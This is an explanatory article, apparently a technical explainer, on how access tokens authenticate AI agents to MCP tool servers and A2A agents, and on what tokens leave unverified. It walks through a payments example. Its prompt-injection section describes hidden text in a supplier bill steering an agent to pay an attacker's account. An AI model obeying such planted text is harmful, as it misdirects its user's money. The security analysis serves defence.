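# Agent identity tokens in tool servers and agent messaging: what they verify and what they leave open

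## Agents, tool servers and access tokens

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps, including calls to outside services. A service that receives such a call usually decides whether to act by checking an access token, a credential that states what its holder may do, on whose authority, at which service and until when. Suppose a company's invoice agent, working for an employee named Maria, has gone through the supplier bills in her inbox and asks a payments server to pay one of them. The server has no access to the inbox or to Maria's instruction, so it must pay or refuse based only on the amount and account in the request and the attached token.

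Inside the agent, the language model chooses each action and the program around it carries the action out. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, a body that publishes internet standards), describes this as a loop. The program sends the model the context so far (Maria's instruction, descriptions of the available functions and the results of earlier calls), and the model picks the next function. The program makes the call, adds the result to the context and repeats the loop until the model or the program's own logic ends the task. So the model picked this payment, but ordinary code sent the request and attached the token. The draft forbids giving the model any access to the credentials.

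The payments server is a tool server, a service that offers functions an agent can call. Its two functions are reading the company's invoices and creating payments. The invoice agent might also message a second agent, such as the supplier's billing agent, to ask whether the bank details on the bill are current. For access control, Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent that receives requests as another protected service, so the invoice agent would present a token to the billing agent just as it would to the payments server.

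The access token comes from OAuth, a standard for giving one application access to a user's account on another. The IETF published OAuth 2.0 in October 2012. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol between AI applications and tool servers (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to send each other tasks and messages, in 2025.

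### The parties to the request

Before OAuth, an application that needed a user's data from another service generally asked for the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text, and it got far more access than it needed, with no time limit. A user could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all of them. Under this arrangement, Maria would have to type her payments login into the invoice agent. OAuth instead gives the application its own credential, which is separate from the user's and allows less access.

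Hardt defines four roles, and each has an occupant here:

- The **resource owner** can grant access to the protected resource. This is Maria. (Strictly, the money belongs to her employer, and she can grant only what the company lets her spend.)
- The **client** is the application that makes requests on the owner's behalf, here the invoice agent.
- The **authorization server** authenticates the owner, obtains approval and issues the token. Here it is the company's login service.
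- The **resource server** holds the resource and accepts tokens. Here it is the payments server, or the supplier's agent when the invoice agent messages that.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses these roles unchanged, with the tool server as the resource server and the MCP client as the OAuth client. The whole mechanism is optional.

The client and the resource owner are separate roles. In an ordinary web application, as Dissanayaka (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, the program that makes the call and the person who clicks "Approve" feel like a single actor, but with an agent they are clearly separate. Maria approves once, and the agent then makes calls on its own, perhaps hundreds, on authority that Dissanayaka describes as lent by the owner and never transferred.

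Authentication establishes who somebody is, and authorization decides what they may do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that when an agent works for a user, the system must authenticate both the agent software and the human, and must also capture the human's intent to delegate. Authorization also happens in two places. The authorization server decides whether to issue a token with the requested permissions, and the payments server later decides whether to carry out the call. The payments server can identify the caller and still refuse, for instance because Maria let the agent read invoices but not pay them.

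### What the token contains

Maria's approval produces a token with these fields:

```
{
  "iss":       "https://login.company.example",
  "sub":       "maria",
  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "aud":       "https://payments.example",
  "scope":     "invoices:read payments:create",
  "exp":       1796119200
}
```

Each line is a claim, which *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines as a piece of information that someone asserts about a subject, written as a name and a value. The payments server has no independent evidence that these claims are true, so it relies on the issuer.

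**iss** is the issuer, the company's authorization server. The payments server rejects any token from an issuer it doesn't already trust, even if the token is otherwise valid.

The **sub** (subject) field identifies Maria. In *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, Bertocci recommends using this field for the resource owner when a person has granted the access. If the invoice agent ran overnight with no user involved, the field would identify the agent instead. Because the field can name either a person or a program, Bertocci warns that if an authorization server lets clients choose their own identifiers, a malicious client could pick one that matches a privileged user's.

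**client_id** is the authorization server's identifier for the calling software. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's identity in this field. It identifies a registered piece of software, but not the language model inside, the contents of the prompt, or which of many running copies sent the request. A receiver can still use it to sort callers into trust tiers, which are levels of access set by the receiver's own policy.

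**aud**, the audience, is the one service that should accept the token. Another tool server that receives it has to turn it away.

**scope** is a space-separated list of labels for the kinds of access that Maria granted. The authorization server defines the labels, and no central registry of them exists, according to Jones and Hardt (2012), the bearer-token companion to Hardt's *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*. Here, `payments:create` covers creating payments but does not specify a payee, amount or invoice number.

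**exp** is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The value above is 10:00 UTC on December 1, 2026, 60 minutes after the authorization server issued the token. The example leaves out the time of issue and the token's unique identifier, which Bertocci's profile also requires.

This token is a JWT, a signed token sent as three blocks of encoded text separated by periods: a header that names the signing algorithm, the fields, and the signature. The issuer signs with a private key, and the payments server checks the signature with the matching public key, without contacting the issuer. If anyone alters a field, say by adding a scope, the check fails. Anyone who holds an unencrypted JWT can still read it, because signing does not hide the contents.

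The alternative is an opaque token, a string that the payments server cannot interpret by itself. The server sends the string to the issuer to check it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines this exchange. The reply has one mandatory field, `active`, which is generally true if the issuer issued the token, the token is within its validity period and the owner has not revoked it. The reply can also include other information, such as the scope, client identifier and subject. If the token is inactive, the server learns nothing else about it, including why it is inactive.

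If Maria withdraws her approval at 09:20, a payments server that looks up an opaque token detects the withdrawal on the next call, whereas one that only checks a JWT's signature and expiry can go on accepting the token until 10:00. Each lookup requires a round trip, and servers may store the answers to reduce load, but Richer notes that a stored answer may be out of date. Both kinds of token convey the same sort of information, and what follows applies to both.

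### Bearer tokens

Maria's token is a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt define as a token that anyone holding it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Suppose the invoice agent writes the token into a log file by mistake and an intruder finds it at 09:10. For the next 50 minutes the intruder can create payments in Maria's name, and nothing in the token will distinguish those requests from the agent's own. Jones and Hardt recommend encrypted connections, a restricted audience and a lifetime of an hour or less, which puts this token at the upper limit. These measures make theft harder and limit the damage, but they do not tie the token to the agent. Doing so requires a sender-constrained token, which works only together with proof of a private key that the rightful caller holds.

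### Four questions about one payment

The payments server would like to know four things before it sends the money:

1. Who is calling? The answer is in `client_id`, on the word of `iss`. With a bearer token this is really an answer about which software received the token, and the server infers that the same software is now using it.
2. For whom? The answer is in `sub`.
3. What did that person grant? The answer is in `scope`, within the limits that `aud` and `exp` set.
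4. Is this payment what Maria wants now? No field answers this.

This gap is easy to miss because the answers to the other questions can be so reliable. Dissanayaka writes of a valid grant, "It does not tell you the agent should have wanted it." For example, one request at 09:40 might pay a supplier the €1,200 on the bill, and another might pay €12,000 to a stranger. Both carry the same token, because the authorization server wrote its fields at 09:00, before the model had picked any payment.

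The optional fields don't help either. Bertocci's profile lets an issuer record when and how the user logged in, but these values stay the same in every later token that derives from the same approval. An agent that exchanges an expiring token for a fresh one gets a new `exp`, but the new token still relies on the user's original consent.

Maria's instruction is reduced to two scope labels well before the token reaches the payments server. She told the agent something like "pay the bills that came in this week". Kasselman and colleagues call this the agent's mission and expect a planning step to translate it into the access the agent needs, but their draft does not cover the translation itself. South contrasts agents with older software, where a user clicks a button or fills in a form and the intent is fairly clear. An agent may get a scanned invoice and a voice command, and has to work out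 from these how much authority the user meant to give it.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. That is true, but this variability seems to be only part of the problem. If an agent that always gave the same output for the same input misread the decimal point on a bill, it would repeat the error every time while presenting a valid token.

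Under Bertocci's profile, the resource server should combine the token's authorization fields with any other contextual information it has when it decides on the current call, but the method is out of scope. A valid token alone therefore doesn't settle the decision under the standard, so it would be unfair to call this limitation a defect in the token format. The rest of the decision is left to whoever runs the payments server, who may have no other information to use.

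### Prompt injection

With agents, an attacker can also exploit this gap without stealing anything. In prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material an agent reads to steer it toward actions its user did not ask for. Suppose the supplier's bill contains a line in white type on a white background, stating that the bank details have changed and giving a new account number. Maria doesn't see the line, but the model receives it in the same context as her instruction and may generate a call that pays the new account. The program then attaches Maria's token, as it does for every call, and the issuer, audience, scope and expiry are all valid. Keeping credentials away from the model, as Kasselman and colleagues require, prevents an attacker from tricking it into disclosing the token, but the program will still attach the token to the call the model generates. A sender-constrained token would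 not help either, because the rightful caller is making the request.

A token doesn't show how an agent is behaving now, and there are three overlapping views on what to do about that. Kasselman and colleagues would apply the existing identity standards fully and develop new ones only where that exposes a gap. South wants agents to act under explicit delegation instead of impersonating their users, which leads to tokens that record how authority passed from the user to the current caller. Others would have the receiver authorize each action separately, using the arguments and context of the call as well as the token.

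## How MCP servers and A2A agents check a caller's token

Whichever view is right, the receiver must first check the token, and MCP and A2A set different rules for that check. MCP specifies nearly every step for getting and presenting a token. A2A requires the receiving agent to authenticate its callers but leaves open which credential they use and how they get it.

MCP's authorization rules are optional. According to Model Context Protocol, servers that offer authorization over HTTP should follow the flow below, and local servers should not. A local server exchanges messages with the AI application through standard input and output (stdio) and typically runs on the user's own machine. It takes its credentials from its environment, such as a variable that holds an access key, so it has no incoming token to check. The payments server is remote, so the HTTP rules apply to it. This section describes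 the July 28, 2026 revision of those rules.

### From the first request to the token

The invoice agent starts without a token for the payments server and without knowing who issues them. It sends its request anyway. Dissanayaka notes that this is correct behavior, because an agent should not have to guess where to get a token. The payments server refuses with status 401, the HTTP code for a missing or invalid credential, and attaches a header like this one:

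```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
    resource_metadata="https://payments.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
    scope="invoices:read payments:create"
```

The `scope` value lists the access the request needs. The `resource_metadata` value is the address of the server's protected resource metadata, a short document that the agent fetches next. This document lists the authorization servers whose tokens the payments server accepts, here only the company's login service. The agent then fetches a second document from the login service. That document gives the addresses for requesting approval and tokens, and lists the features the service supports.

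The agent gets the login location from the server it is trying to use. This is convenient when the two have not connected before, but a malicious tool server can send the agent to an authorization server that an attacker controls. The issuer check, described below, addresses one attack that can start this way.

The agent also needs a client identifier at the authorization server, and MCP allows three ways to get one. An administrator can register the agent in advance, as the company did here with `invoice-agent`. The identifier can instead be the web address of a Client ID Metadata Document, a description of the software that the agent's developer publishes and the authorization server fetches when needed. The third way, which MCP now discourages, is Dynamic Client Registration, in which the agent posts its description to the authorization server and receives an identifier in return. These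 methods differ in how much they prove about the caller, which matters when a receiver decides how far to trust it.

The agent can now ask for Maria's approval. It opens her browser at an address like this (the line breaks are only for reading):

```
https://login.company.example/authorize
    ?response_type=code
    &client_id=invoice-agent
    &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Finvoice-agent.company.example%2Fcallback
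    &scope=invoices%3Aread%20payments%3Acreate
    &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fpayments.example
    &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2Owv...
    &code_challenge_method=S256
    &state=af0ifjsldkj
```

After Maria logs in and approves, the login service redirects her browser to the agent's address with an authorization code, a short-lived string that the agent exchanges for the access token. An attacker may be able to intercept the code in the browser, so MCP requires a protection called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange).

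PKCE ties the code to the program that asked for it. Before opening the browser, the agent generates a random secret, the verifier, and puts only a hash of it in the address:

```
code_challenge = BASE64URL( SHA-256( code_verifier ) )
```

When the agent redeems the code, it also sends the verifier. The login service hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge it received earlier. An intruder who has seen the code and the challenge still can't redeem the code, because nobody can feasibly recover a random secret from its SHA-256 hash. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, the agent must check the login service's metadata for PKCE support and refuse to continue if the metadata lists no supported method.

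### The resource parameter and the issuer check

The `resource` value in the address above names the server where the agent intends to use the token. The agent must send it with the approval request and again when it redeems the code. The login service then writes it into the token's audience field, `aud`. Dissanayaka considers `resource` the most important parameter in the request. Suppose the login service also issues tokens for a calendar server that turns out to be malicious. If tokens had no audience, the calendar server could reuse a token the agent sent it at the payments server, which trusts the same issuer.

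This protection works only if the authorization server supports the parameter. MCP clients must send it even if the server ignores it, so an agent can follow every rule and still receive a token without the right audience. The payments server must then reject the token, and the connection fails, unless the payments server can verify in some other way that the token was meant for it.

The issuer check protects the agent against a mix-up attack, in which an attacker who runs one authorization server obtains a code issued by another. Suppose the invoice agent connects to a stranger's tool server, which lists the attacker's authorization server as its own. The agent sends Maria's browser to the attacker's server, which redirects it to the company's login service with the agent's client identifier and PKCE challenge copied into the address. Maria sees her usual login page and approves, and the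 login service returns a genuine code to the agent. The agent still treats the attacker's server as the source of the code, so it sends the code there. PKCE doesn't help, because the agent sends the verifier along with the code.

To prevent this, the agent records which issuer it expects before it opens the browser. The redirect that returns the authorization code should include an `iss` value naming the authorization server that produced it. In the attack above, the agent would have recorded the attacker's server, but the `iss` value would name the company's login service, so the agent must discard the response. The Model Context Protocol requires the two strings to match exactly, so a trailing slash in only one of them counts as a mismatch. The agent must also reject the response if the `iss` value is missing and the authorization server's metadata indicates that the server includes one.

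However, if no `iss` value arrives and the metadata didn't advertise one, the agent proceeds. Authorization servers *should* send the value but don't have to, so the check protects Maria only if her company's login service sends it. According to the specification, a later revision is expected to make sending it compulsory.

Once the issuer matches, the agent sends the code, the verifier and the `resource` value to the authorization server and receives an access token. The server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent sends only to that server to get new access tokens without asking Maria again.

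### What the payments server checks on each call

The agent repeats its original request with the token in a header:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiIs...
```

MCP requires this header on every HTTP request and forbids putting the token in the web address. The payments server has to verify four things:

1. The token comes from an authorization server that it trusts, and nobody has altered it.
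2. The token is still valid.
3. The audience is the payments server.
4. The scope covers the requested operation. A broad scope can include narrower ones, and the server must take this into account.

If one of the first three checks fails, the server treats the token as invalid. A failure of the fourth means that the token is good but insufficient, and the reply differs accordingly:

| Status | When the server sends it | What the agent can do |
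|---|---|---|
| 401 | No token, or one that is invalid, expired or meant for another server | Get a new token |
| 403 | A valid token without the necessary scope | Ask for more access |
| 400 | A malformed authorization request | Correct the request |

The server may not forward the token to any other service, a ban that matters more when several services act in a chain.

Before July 2026, an MCP client opened a connection with a handshake, and the server could assign it a session identifier for later requests. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removes both. MCP already required a token on every request, but Nwodo and Garg (2026) point out that some designs had used the session to carry context about the caller. A server that identified the caller once and then relied on the session identifier must now identify the caller on every request. Clients should also include their name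 and version in every request, but they supply these details themselves, so a server should use the `client_id` in the token to identify the caller.

The €12,000 transfer from the earlier example still passes all four checks. MCP partly addresses this by letting a server require different scopes depending on the arguments of the call. The company could accept `payments:create` for payments up to €5,000 and require a second scope, say `payments:create-large`, above that. The server would then reject the €12,000 transfer with a 403 and allow the €1,200 payment. The server's operator would have to create this rule, since MCP does not define scopes for particular tools or amounts. The rule also would not stop a €1,200 payment to the wrong account.

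### Step-up authorization

A 403 reply does not have to end the task. Suppose Maria had at first let the agent only read invoices, so that its token contained just `invoices:read`. The agent reads this week's bills without trouble and then tries to create a payment. The server replies:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
    scope="payments:create",
    resource_metadata="https://payments.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
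    error_description="Creating a payment requires payments:create"
```

The agent now goes through what MCP calls step-up authorization:

1. It reads the missing scope, `payments:create`, from the reply.
2. It combines this with the scopes it asked for before, which gives `invoices:read payments:create`.
3. It sends Maria's browser back to the login service with the combined list, a new PKCE challenge and the same `resource` value.
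4. Maria approves, and the agent receives a new token with both scopes.
5. It retries the payment. If the server keeps refusing, the agent should give up after a few attempts.

The second step is needed because a server doesn't have to repeat scopes that the agent already has. If the agent asked only for `payments:create`, the new token might no longer allow it to read invoices. The next read would then fail and trigger another step-up. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists this rule among the six changes to authorization in the July revision and connects it to long-running agents, which may need more privileges as they learn more.

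Step-up authorization is recommended for an agent that works for a user. An agent that runs overnight on its own behalf may try it or abort, which seems sensible because there may be no one available to approve the request.

Step-up improves on asking for everything at the start, because Maria decides about payments only when the agent tries to make one. But the approval request still doesn't specify a payee or amount, so the new token works for any payment until it expires. Access also accumulates because the agent requests old and new scopes together. An agent that once needed to pay a bill will ask for `payments:create` again at its next step-up, even if that step-up is for something else.

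Dissanayaka describes step-up as OAuth that relies on human clicks but is applied to an autonomous caller, and wants the software around the model to check that each escalation matches what the user intended. Such a check would be useful against prompt injection. If hidden text in a bill leads the agent to try to pay the wrong account, the 403 causes an ordinary approval request to appear in Maria's browser. She will probably approve it because she did ask the agent to pay bills.

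### How MCP's rules developed

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP began with a single AI application connecting to a local program, and its first version had no formal authorization for remote servers. MCP added OAuth in early 2025, according to ddidentity's *MCP Authentication*. It builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft that updates OAuth 2.0 with security lessons learned since.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
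|---|---|
| November 5, 2024 | First release, without formal authorization for remote servers |
| March 26, 2025 | OAuth 2.1 flow; in the specification's example, the tool server also issues the tokens |
| June 18, 2025 | Tool server becomes a resource server that points clients to its authorization server; `resource` parameter required |
| November 25, 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents; PKCE with SHA-256 mandatory; agents can ask for permissions progressively |
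| July 28, 2026 | Clients must check the issuer when the response names one; client credentials tied to their issuer; Dynamic Client Registration deprecated; sessions removed |

The March 2025 arrangement was optional, since Model Context Protocol (2025) already allowed a separate authorization server. But developers who followed the example had to build a login system into each tool server. One of the 2026 changes ties client credentials to their issuer, so an agent must not present credentials from one authorization server to another, and must register again if a tool server switches to a new authorization server.

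Tabata points out that none of the 2026 changes is a new idea in OAuth. They matter more for MCP because one client may deal with many tool servers, each with its own authorization server, and can mistake one for another. Old clients will also remain in use for a while. MCP's policy is to keep deprecated features for at least twelve months, so a company that wants to stop accepting Dynamic Client Registration sooner has to set its own cutoff.

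### How an A2A agent authenticates its callers

A2A's first stable release, version 1.0, came out in March 2026, according to Google Open Source Blog's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). The protocol treats agents as ordinary business applications and keeps identity out of its messages. Callers send their credentials in the HTTP header, as in MCP, or in the equivalent place if the agents use another transport.

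The invoice agent begins by fetching the Agent Card of the supplier's billing agent. This is a public document, usually at a standard address on the agent's domain, that describes what the agent does, where to reach it and how callers must authenticate. Part of the billing agent's card might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "Supplier Billing Agent",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://billing.supplier.example/a2a",
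      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "securitySchemes": {
    "supplier-login": {
      "oauth2SecurityScheme": {
        "flows": {
          "clientCredentials": {
            "tokenUrl": "https://login.supplier.example/token",
            "scopes": { "bills:query": "Ask about bills and bank details" }
          }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `securitySchemes` field lists the accepted forms of authentication. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows five: an API key, standard HTTP authentication such as a password or bearer token, OAuth, OpenID Connect (a login standard), and mutual TLS, in which the caller proves its identity with a certificate. The supplier has chosen OAuth's client credentials flow, in which a program obtains a token for itself without a user's involvement. The billing agent can therefore tell that the company's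 invoice agent is calling, but the token doesn't identify Maria.

A2A doesn't specify how the invoice agent gets its credential. The card gives the address of the supplier's login service, but A2A has no counterpart to MCP's sequence of discovery, registration and approval. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, describes the work this requires between companies. Someone has to register the invoice agent with the supplier's login service, exchange a secret and manage it, then repeat this for every other partner and every other agent. Client ID Metadata Documents, which MCP already recommends, would remove most of this work, but they are still a draft standard.

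The invoice agent must attach the credential to every request, and the billing agent must authenticate every request against the requirements on its card. However, the card's `securitySchemes` field is optional, and an agent that declares no scheme has no requirement to enforce. Authorization is also optional in MCP, so both protocols allow servers that accept anonymous callers.

### What the caller may do

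A2A leaves authorization to the receiving agent. Under the specification, this agent decides based on the caller's identity and its own policies, and may also consider the requested skill, the attempted action, data access rules and any OAuth scopes. A skill is an ability the agent advertises on its card, which can state separate security requirements for each skill.

These requirements are harder to enforce when a request doesn't name the tool or skill the caller wants. An MCP request names the tool the client is calling, and since July 2026 the client must also repeat that name in an HTTP header. AGNTCY notes that an A2A message has no field for naming a skill. If the invoice agent writes "please confirm the bank details on bill 118", the billing agent has to work out from this text which of its skills to use.

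The supplier might require one scope for confirming bank details and a stronger one for changing them. If the billing agent's language model selects the skill for each message, that selection also determines which scope the caller needs. A cleverly worded message could then be treated as a request to confirm the details during the scope check but still lead to a change. The supplier can prevent this by checking the scope again in ordinary code just before the change takes effect, but it has to build that check itself.

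AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation it wants. Since the caller could lie, the declaration could only narrow the caller's existing permissions, and the receiver would still have to check the work it actually performs. Nobody has registered such an extension yet.

A2A is more specific about access to tasks. A task is its unit of work, with an identifier, a state and a history of messages, and it can outlast a single connection. The billing agent serves many customers, and one customer's agent must not be able to read another's bills by guessing or finding a task identifier. The billing agent must therefore check the caller's access before it shows, cancels or sends updates about a task, and it may list only the tasks that the caller is allowed to see. The check must come before any database query that could reveal whether a task exists. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare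 (2026) advises developers to give the same answer for a task that doesn't exist and one that the caller may not see, so that an attacker can't find valid identifiers by trial and error. The supplier still decides who may see which tasks, for instance whether Maria's colleagues can see those that her agent started.

When a task takes a long time, the invoice agent can register an address for updates, and the billing agent becomes the caller when it sends them. The billing agent must include the credential that the invoice agent supplied for this purpose, and the invoice agent must check it. Without this check, anyone who discovered the address could send a false message that the supplier had confirmed the new bank details.

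### What a signed Agent Card proves

The supplier can sign its Agent Card. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* presents signed cards as a means of cryptographic identity verification, but they identify only the agent that receives the call, not the caller.

To sign a card, the supplier puts the card's content into a standard form with fixed field order and spacing, so that the same card always produces the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with a private key. The invoice agent puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. The check fails if someone changed the card in transit.

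Verifying a card's signature protects the invoice agent against an attack that Ghumare calls shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. An agent that trusted the copy would send its questions about bank details to the attacker and accept the answers. Signing is optional, though, and the specification only recommends that clients verify a signature before they trust a card.

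An attacker could also give a false card a valid signature. The signature can include the address of the public key, so the attacker could sign with their own key and point to it. The invoice agent is safer if it already knows the supplier's key or insists that the key come from the supplier's domain. Ghumare stresses that even then the company must decide separately whether to deal with the key's holder. A properly signed card can also contain a prompt injection in its descriptions, which the calling agent's model may read.

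None of this gives the billing agent any information about its caller. The invoice agent may have its own signed card if it also accepts requests, but an A2A message has no standard field for the sender's card. The billing agent identifies the invoice agent only by the credential in the header. If that credential is a bearer token, an intruder who steals it can read the supplier's genuine card, verify its signature and then call the billing agent as `invoice-agent`.

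### Asking for permission in the middle of a task

An A2A agent may need a credential or a person's approval partway through a task. Suppose the invoice agent reports that a bill charges for the same delivery twice, and it asks the billing agent to cancel the bill. The supplier requires a person on the customer's side to approve cancellations. The billing agent changes the task's state to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and normally adds a message explaining what it needs.

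The invoice agent can dispute or reject the request, provide the authorization itself, or contact Maria. If it is working on a task for a third agent, such as a finance assistant that Maria talks to, it can put its own task into the same state. The request then moves up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide.

If Maria's approval produces a credential, the specification recommends that the billing agent receive it directly, over a secure channel outside the A2A messages. If the credential traveled back through the finance assistant and the invoice agent, both could read it and perhaps use it. Agents that pass it along the chain anyway should encrypt it and bind it to the agent that asked for it. The May 2025 version of A2A Protocol was less strict and had the client send the new credential in its next message.

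According to a passage AGNTCY quotes from the specification's working draft, A2A does not define the scope, validity or revocation of the credential that results from Maria's approval. The implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension must define them. Under the draft, an agent must not treat the change of state as permission for anything, or assume that a credential obtained for one interruption also covers later messages in the same task. So if the billing agent finds a second faulty bill ten minutes later, it cannot reuse Maria's first approval unless the implementation, the issuer or an extension allows it.

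### What each protocol fixes and what it leaves open

| | MCP, July 2026 revision | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to authenticate callers | Only for servers that support authorization | For every request, under the schemes on the Agent Card |
| Credential | OAuth access token | One of five kinds, chosen by the receiver |
| How the caller gets it | Specified step by step | Outside the protocol |
| Audience check | Required | Depends on the credential |
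| Name of the requested operation | In every tool call | Absent; the receiver infers it |
| Missing permission | 403 reply, then step-up | Task pauses until someone authorizes it |
| What a new approval covers | The added scopes, also for later calls | Left to the implementation, the issuer or an extension |
| Which caller may do what | Local scopes and policy | Local policy |

When an agent needs authority it doesn't have, MCP's step-up process specifies how the agent finds out which scope is missing and how to request it. A2A standardizes the request for authority but doesn't define what the answer means. AGNTCY's claim that neither protocol specifies what happens in this situation is therefore too strong for MCP, but closer to the truth for A2A.

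The difference partly reflects what each protocol is for. A tool server offers a fixed set of functions, so its operator can attach a scope to each one in advance, whereas an A2A agent accepts plain-language requests that its operator can't all list beforehand. A2A's looser rules also let a company keep the API keys or certificates it already uses with its partners, but a developer who connects to ten partners may have to handle ten different arrangements.

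The last row is much the same for both protocols, since neither has a rule for how much access a caller should get once the receiver has identified it as `invoice-agent`.

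## How a verified identity becomes a trust tier

The company that runs the payments server has to write that rule itself, because the token supplies only the caller's name. The rule might be as short as "`invoice-agent` may pay up to €500 at a time". A company with many callers will probably sort them into a few trust tiers and set limits for each tier, since a separate rule for every caller is hard to maintain.

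Neither MCP nor A2A has a field for a trust tier. The client description in Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) contains an identifier, a display name, web addresses and login methods. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists fields such as name, provider, version, capabilities and security schemes for an A2A Agent Card. The card also describes the agent that receives the call, not the caller.

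Someone other than the caller has to assign the tier, because otherwise every attacker would claim the highest one. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes that a governance platform assign the tiers in AGTP, a separate agent protocol. A score based on each agent's behavior would be sent with its identity. The payments server would then have to rely on the platform's judgment, and the company would still have to decide how much money agents in each tier can move.

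### What a client identifier proves

The company can start with how the agent got its client identifier. Under MCP, an agent should use a pre-registered identifier if it has one, otherwise a Client ID Metadata Document, and Dynamic Client Registration only as a fallback.

**Pre-registration** shows that someone set up the client in advance. An administrator created the entry for `invoice-agent`, so presumably someone at the company looked at the software first. But MCP also counts a client as pre-registered when a user registers it and types its identifier into the application. In that case, perhaps nobody but the user has vetted it.

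**Client ID Metadata Documents** show that the client's description comes from a particular web domain. Suppose Maria's colleague Tom uses a bookkeeping agent from an outside vendor. Its identifier is a web address, where the vendor publishes this document:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://books.example/agent.json",
  "client_name": "Books Agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://books.example/callback"],
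  "token_endpoint_auth_methods_supported": ["private_key_jwt"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://books.example/keys.json"
}
```

The company's login service fetches the document and checks that the `client_id` inside matches the address exactly. It also checks that the redirect address in the agent's request is on the list, so the authorization code can only go to an address the vendor chose. The last two lines are optional and publish a public key. If they are included, the agent must prove that it holds the matching private key when it requests a token.

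Parecki (2025), who co-wrote the draft standard, summarizes the model as "If you trust example.com, you trust the client." Under this model, the company learns who is responsible for the agent but not whether the agent is any good, since anyone can buy a domain and publish a document.

**Dynamic Client Registration** proves little more than that someone registered a client. South calls these clients anonymous because nothing links them to a developer or an accountable organization. Each client supplies its own description, so an attacker can register a program as "Invoice Agent" and receive a valid identifier for it.

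The payments server can't tell how a client registered from a token like Maria's, which has only a `client_id`. An identifier that starts with `https://` may not be the address of a metadata document, because, as Parecki and Smith (2026) warn in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, an authorization server may issue such identifiers for other reasons. So the login service must pass on how each client registered, or the payments server must keep its own list.

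### Impersonation on localhost

Metadata documents work less well for agents that run on a user's own computer. A desktop agent often receives its authorization code at an address such as `http://localhost:3000/callback`, which refers to port 3000 on the same machine. Every computer has a localhost, so the vendor doesn't own this address the way it owns `books.example`.

Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, describe the resulting attack. Suppose Tom has installed a malicious program:

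1. The program starts a login and gives the metadata address of the vendor's desktop agent as its own `client_id`.
2. It listens on the localhost port that the genuine agent uses.
3. Tom approves, and his browser delivers the code to the malicious program.

The login service receives the correct document, and Tom sees the correct name. PKCE doesn't help, because the malicious program started the login and so has the verifier. Dynamic Client Registration has the same weakness.

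The Model Context Protocol requires the login service to show the hostname of the redirect address, and recommends an extra warning if the client lists only localhost addresses. Neither is likely to help Tom much, because the genuine desktop agent produces the same screen.

For a stronger defense, the vendor could run a service that signs a short-lived statement for each genuine copy of the agent. The service could use Apple's DeviceCheck or Android's Play Integrity to check that a copy running on a phone is genuine. Such checks don't exist on every platform, and Carleton and Parecki concede that an attacker could still relay requests to the signing service. They leave a full solution out of their proposal.

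### Trust policies for domains

An authorization server can decide which domains it accepts. Carleton and Parecki distinguish open servers, which take any client with an HTTPS address, from protected servers, which take only certain domains or clients. Parecki and Smith suggest some policies in between:

- Show an extra warning to the first 100 users who authorize a client.
- Warn users if the client's domain is new.
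- Keep a list of trusted domains, such as everything under `*.example.com`, and show their clients' users fewer warnings.

A company can also register an agent's metadata address in advance, which Parecki and Smith expect to be common in enterprises. The company vets the agent as it would under ordinary pre-registration, but the vendor can still publish and replace its own keys.

A list of trusted domains extends trust to anyone who can publish a document on one of those domains. For example, an authorization server may host metadata documents for developers who are still testing their agents. The July 2026 version of Parecki and Smith's draft says that clients with documents hosted this way should get less trust than clients that publish their own documents.

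### What can change behind the same identifier

When the payments server reads `https://books.example/agent.json` in a token, it is tempting to think that it knows which agent is calling. But "which agent" could refer to at least four things:

| Kind of identity | Example | What can change while `client_id` stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The company that owns `books.example` | The domain can expire and pass to a new owner |
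| Software product | Books Agent | The version, redirect addresses and signing keys |
| Running instance | The copy now working for Tom | The number of copies and the machines they run on |
| Model, prompt and tools | The language model, its instructions and the functions it can call | All of them |

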